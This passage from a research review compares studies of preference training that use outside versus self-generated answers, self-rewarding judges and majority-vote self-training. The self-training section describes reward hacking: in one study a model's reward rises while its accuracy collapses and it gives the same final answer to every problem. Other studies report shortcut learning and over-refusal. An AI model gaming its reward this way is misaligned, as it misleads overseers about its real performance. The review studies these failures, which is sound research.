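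Each configuration ran only once, in 2024. GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, scored the candidates, judged the benchmark and was one of the opponents, so part of the measured gain may reflect the trained model's closer resemblance to GPT-4o.

Always preferring the teacher's answer was no better than leaving it out. In the first round of the main run, GPT-4o, the teacher, rated its own answers 4.86 on average and the model's 3.28. By the third round, the model's answers averaged 0.26 points higher than the teacher's. Always preferring the teacher's answer was therefore right for most pairs at the start but wrong for many by the end. SPIN's rule has this weakness. The teacher's answers seem to have helped when they could be either preferred or rejected.

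### TSO against self-rewarding

In self-rewarding methods, a model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them itself and trains on the best and worst. Chen and colleagues compared TSO with a modified version in which an outside model, Qwen2 72B, did the scoring. These are the AlignBench scores over three rounds:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSO | 6.08 | 6.43 | 6.74 | 6.96 |
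| Modified self-rewarding | 6.08 | 6.22 | 6.12 | 6.21 |

TSO kept improving, while self-rewarding gained little after its first round. The model's judgement can't be the cause of this difference, because the model did not choose the preferred answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model's answers share its flaws, so choosing among those answers can't correct them.

Half of TSO's pairs used answers from the model being trained as the preferred answers, and the other half drew them equally from people and a 175-billion-parameter model. TSO also used answers from older and smaller models as the rejected answers and trained with the dual-clip loss, so the comparison changes the preferred answers, the rejected answers and the loss together.

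A DPO baseline in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of the preferred answers. In its training pairs, the preferred answer was always human and the rejected answer came from the 175-billion-parameter model. After three rounds, the baseline scored 6.40, which is 0.19 points above self-rewarding, while TSO scored 0.75 points above self-rewarding. Using human answers as the preferred ones might therefore account for about a quarter of TSO's lead, although the baseline and self-rewarding also differ in their rejected answers.

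### Human-written and self-generated refusals

Safety training provides the clearest examples of harm from outside answers. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model built at the Chinese video company Bilibili. The report compares two sources of preferred answers to unsafe requests, a collection of human-written refusals and the model's own refusals, which were produced using a system prompt (a hidden instruction placed before the conversation).

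Training on the human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and lose earlier abilities (catastrophic forgetting). The model's own refusals avoided both problems, so Li and colleagues adopted them. They attribute the difference to the high perplexity of the human-written refusals but report no refusal rates, perplexities or benchmark scores for the comparison.

The published example suggests another explanation. The human-written refusal to a question about how to make a computer virus consists of an apology, a statement that the model can't answer "this question for now" and an invitation to ask another question, so it could be a reply to any prompt. In the self-generated refusal, the stated reason for refusing is that the request is about computer viruses. Training on generic refusals could therefore teach a model to refuse regardless of the request, even if those refusals had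 low perplexity. Training the model on specific human-written refusals, or on generic ones in its own words, would test the two explanations separately.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, measured how the source of answers affects safety. They fine-tuned six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then trained each with DPO on several versions of the same 10,000 safety prompts. They sent each resulting model 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the model's answer the highest harmfulness score.

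| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | What decided the label | Attack success, average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen answer from the dataset | Model's own | Source | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | Model's own | Source | 53.8% |
| A larger open model | Model's own | Source | 54.8% |
| Best answer from six small models | Worst from the same pool | Reward model | 28.3% |
| Best answer from all 11 models | Worst from the same pool | Reward model | 22.2% |
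| Original dataset | Original dataset | Human labellers | 25.7% |
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | Reward model | 14.3% |

Using only the model's own answers gave the lowest attack success for all six models. With 100 requests per model, some of the individual gaps are within sampling error, but chance is unlikely to explain the same result in all six.

Yet the largest difference in the table is between labelling answers by their source and labelling them by comparison. Pairs containing many outside answers still cut attack success to between 22 and 28 per cent when a reward model or people chose the winner. A fixed rule that prefers the outside answer rejects the model's own even when it is a safe refusal. Wang and colleagues also describe pairs that combined GPT-4o's answers with the model's own and let the reward model choose. They omit these pairs from their full table of safety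 results, although including them would help to separate the effect of the source from the effect of the label.

The training curves show reward inflation. When the preferred answer always came from GPT-4o, the DPO loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, which requires a wide reward margin, but the model remained easy to attack. A simple classifier could tell GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly. With self-generated pairs, the classifier made more mistakes and the loss fell gradually.

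Wang and colleagues could not identify the shortcut that the model had learned. With the original human-chosen answers, attack success was 51 per cent. In separate runs, it was 49 per cent when they matched the average length of preferred and rejected answers, 60 per cent when they removed formatting marks, and 53 per cent when they matched the answers' relevance to the prompt. General benchmarks would not have revealed the problem, because Llama-3.1-8B's average score stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 for every source of answers.

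Training a model on its own refusals can make it refuse less often. This happened in Razin and colleagues' experiments, where most preference pairs contrasted one refusal with another. The difference between the two answers may matter more than whether the model wrote the preferred one.

*3D-Properties* (2024), an earlier comparison, also favoured the model's own answers. It tested all four combinations of outside and self-generated answers as the preferred and rejected answers. Training was most stable, and results were best, when the model wrote both. In the mathematics experiments, however, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of the model's own solutions, while the outside pairs used the dataset's solution as the preferred answer and one from an older, weaker model as the rejected answer. Those experiments, too, therefore changed both the source of the answers and the way the preferred one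 was chosen.

### When the model also picks the winner

A model can write both answers without judging them. If it does both, training changes the judge as well as the answers.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, studied how accurate such a judge needs to be. They used GPT-5 to evaluate both the answers and the model's own verdicts on them. On safety prompts, the verdicts of Llama-3.1-8B agreed with GPT-5's for 84.8 per cent of its answers. The researchers then flipped some of the correct verdicts and ran three rounds of self-rewarding:

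| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in answer quality after three rounds, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no flips) | +2.3 |
| 80.6% | +0.3 |
| About 76% | −6.1 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 |

Correcting some wrong verdicts instead raised answer quality by 5.7 points. The original judge was therefore only just accurate enough for self-rewarding to help. The accuracy required depends on the model and the task, and real judging errors may do more or less harm than random flips.

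A control run with a frozen judge shows that the damage builds up mainly because the judge keeps training. Both runs shared the first update, and then the judge was frozen in one and kept training in the other. At 72.1 per cent initial agreement, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 points when the judge kept training, but by only 0.1 when it was frozen. The total fall with continued training was 13.3 points, so the first update accounts for about half a point. At 17.0 per cent initial agreement, quality fell by a further 48.8 points when the judge kept training and 6.0 when it was frozen.

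Zhu and colleagues trace this to the parameters that answering and judging share. Let g_answer be the gradient of the loss used to train the answers, g_judge the gradient of a loss that measures judging errors, and η the learning rate. One small update then has this effect:

change in judging loss ≈ −η · (g_answer · g_judge)

If the two gradients, g_answer and g_judge, point in similar directions, learning to answer better also improves the judging. Wrong labels can make them point in opposing directions. The update then makes the judge worse, and its next set of labels contains more errors. This argument covers a single step and doesn't prove that repeated training must collapse.

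The answer quality of the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 88.6 to 45.4 per cent after three rounds on ordinary prompts, even though no errors had been added deliberately. The proposed remedy weakens the part of each update that would change the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers. It raised the final quality to 84.4 per cent, still below the starting level. For the three stronger models, which improved under ordinary self-rewarding, the remedy lowered final quality by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

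Freezing the judge doesn't correct the errors it already makes. Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-7B on prompts ordered so that the ones it judged badly came first. With a frozen judge, answer quality fell from 86.6 to 79.1 per cent in one round and stayed near that level. It ended at 81.7 per cent with their own remedy.

In mathematics, a vote among a model's own answers can replace the judge. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem and rewarded those whose final answer matched the most common one. This is reinforcement learning rather than training on pairs, but the model again supplies its own labels.

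Training a model to agree with its own most common answer can raise its reward much more than its accuracy. Suppose 60 per cent of its solutions to one problem are correct, while on a second problem 30 per cent are correct and 50 per cent share the same wrong answer. If training makes every solution match the most common answer to its problem, the average reward rises from 0.55 to 1, but average accuracy rises only from 45 to 50 per cent. A model that writes the same final answer to every problem also earns a reward of 1, and its accuracy would be close to zero.

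Shafayat and colleagues saw both stages on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems. Held-out accuracy at first roughly doubled, rising about as fast as it did with correct labels. After 400 to 600 steps it began to fall, then collapsed as the reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped. The solutions became almost random text that ended in the same final answer for every problem.

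When the labels came from the original model's votes and were stored before training, accuracy stayed stable at a similar level. As with the frozen judge, the model could no longer raise its reward by changing the labels. Training only on the easiest third of the problems delayed the decline. Holding out 1 per cent of the problems with correct answers was enough to find a good stopping point.

### Mixing outside and self-generated answers

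Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, combined the two sources in equal parts. Half of their pairs contained two answers from other models, and half contained two of the model's own. A reward model chose the preferred answer in every pair, and the number of pairs stayed the same across methods. They tested Tülu-3-8B-SFT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two public datasets, with these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

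| | Tülu, UltraFeedback | Llama, UltraFeedback | Tülu, HelpSteer2 | Llama, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.52 | 24.36 | 8.52 | 24.36 |
| Outside answers only | 14.23 | 27.87 | 14.74 | 24.81 |
| Own answers only | 15.17 | 27.28 | 15.26 | 25.09 |
| Half and half | 20.64 | 29.41 | 21.11 | 29.12 |

Neither source was clearly better alone, but the mixture scored higher than either one in all four cases. The paper's summary gives an average gain of 6.03 points over the single sources, but that figure matches only the Tülu results. The average over both models is about 4.5 points. When Li and Khashabi varied the proportions on UltraFeedback, an equal mixture scored highest for both models.

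The better source of answers depended on the task. Training Llama on its own answers gave a win rate 5.7 points higher in mathematics and 7.0 points higher in coding than training it on outside answers. Outside answers gave a win rate 2.9 points higher in creative writing and 3.3 points higher in personal recommendations. This may be because a model's own attempts at a problem often include a correct solution, while its stories and suggestions tend to be similar to one another.

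Making the model's own answers more varied did not produce the same benefit. Llama scored 26.9 when trained on ordinary samples and 26.2 when trained on much more random ones. Explicitly asking it for different answers lowered the score to 21.4, because the answers were worse. Filtering the outside pairs helped more. Li and Khashabi kept only the 40 per cent with the highest total reward, mixed them with the same number of self-generated pairs, and got better results than with the unfiltered mixture.

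Another option is to mix sources within each pair. *AIR* (2025) collected four answers from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and four from other models for each prompt. Pairing each outside answer with one of Tülu's scored 1.38 points higher than training on only outside answers and 2.56 points higher than training on only Tülu's. Every version used four pairs per prompt with the same distribution of quality gaps, so larger gaps can't explain the result.

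Wang and colleagues' unsafe models also trained on pairs that combined outside and self-generated answers, but the outside answer was always the preferred one. *AIR* chose the preferred answer by quality score. Mixed pairs may therefore be useful as long as the preferred answer can't be identified by its source.

Pan and colleagues describe a procedure in which the preferred answer can come from either the dataset or the model. For a chosen share of prompts, the model writes eight answers and a reward model picks the best. The procedure then pairs that answer with the dataset's preferred answer and labels the one with the lower reward score as rejected.

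In DNO, the share of preferred answers from each source also changes with the scores. In the main Llama run, GPT-4o supplied the preferred answer in about 51 per cent of new pairs in the first round, 34 per cent in the second and 28 per cent in the third. The length-controlled win rates after those rounds were 39.0, 41.6 and 45.3 per cent. Tsai and colleagues did not compare this changing mixture with a fixed one.

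### What each ablation changed

Most of these experiments changed the rejected answers or the labels along with the preferred answers. The refusal comparison appears to have changed only the preferred answers, but it has no figures. The two experiments on judging kept the model's own answers and changed only where the labels came from.

| Source | What the researchers swapped | What else changed | Which measure moved |
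|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues | Removed GPT-4o's answers | Rejected answers, number of pairs | Length-controlled win rate −6.9, raw −0.9 |
| Tsai and colleagues | Always preferred GPT-4o's answer | Number and mix of pairs | Length-controlled win rate −8.7, raw +0.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Model's own best answers for TSO's mixture | Rejected answers, loss | AlignBench after three rounds, 6.21 → 6.96 |
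| Li and colleagues | Human-written refusals for self-generated ones | How specific the refusals were | Less over-refusal and forgetting, no figures |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o's answers for the model's own best | Choice of rejected answers, labelling method | Attack success, 53.8% → 14.3% |
| *3D-Properties* | Outside answers for the model's own, on either or both sides | Labelling method, in mathematics | Stability and test results improved |
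| Li and Khashabi | Outside pairs for an equal mixture, on UltraFeedback | Rejected answers | Length-controlled win rate, +6.4 for Tülu and +1.5 for Llama |
| *AIR* | Self-generated pairs for mixed pairs | Rejected answers | Benchmark results, +2.56 |
| Zhu and colleagues | A judge that keeps training for a frozen one | Nothing, after a shared first update | Further fall in answer quality, 12.8 → 0.1 points |
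| Shafayat and colleagues | Votes by the current model for stored votes by the original | Nothing else reported | Accuracy stayed stable instead of collapsing |
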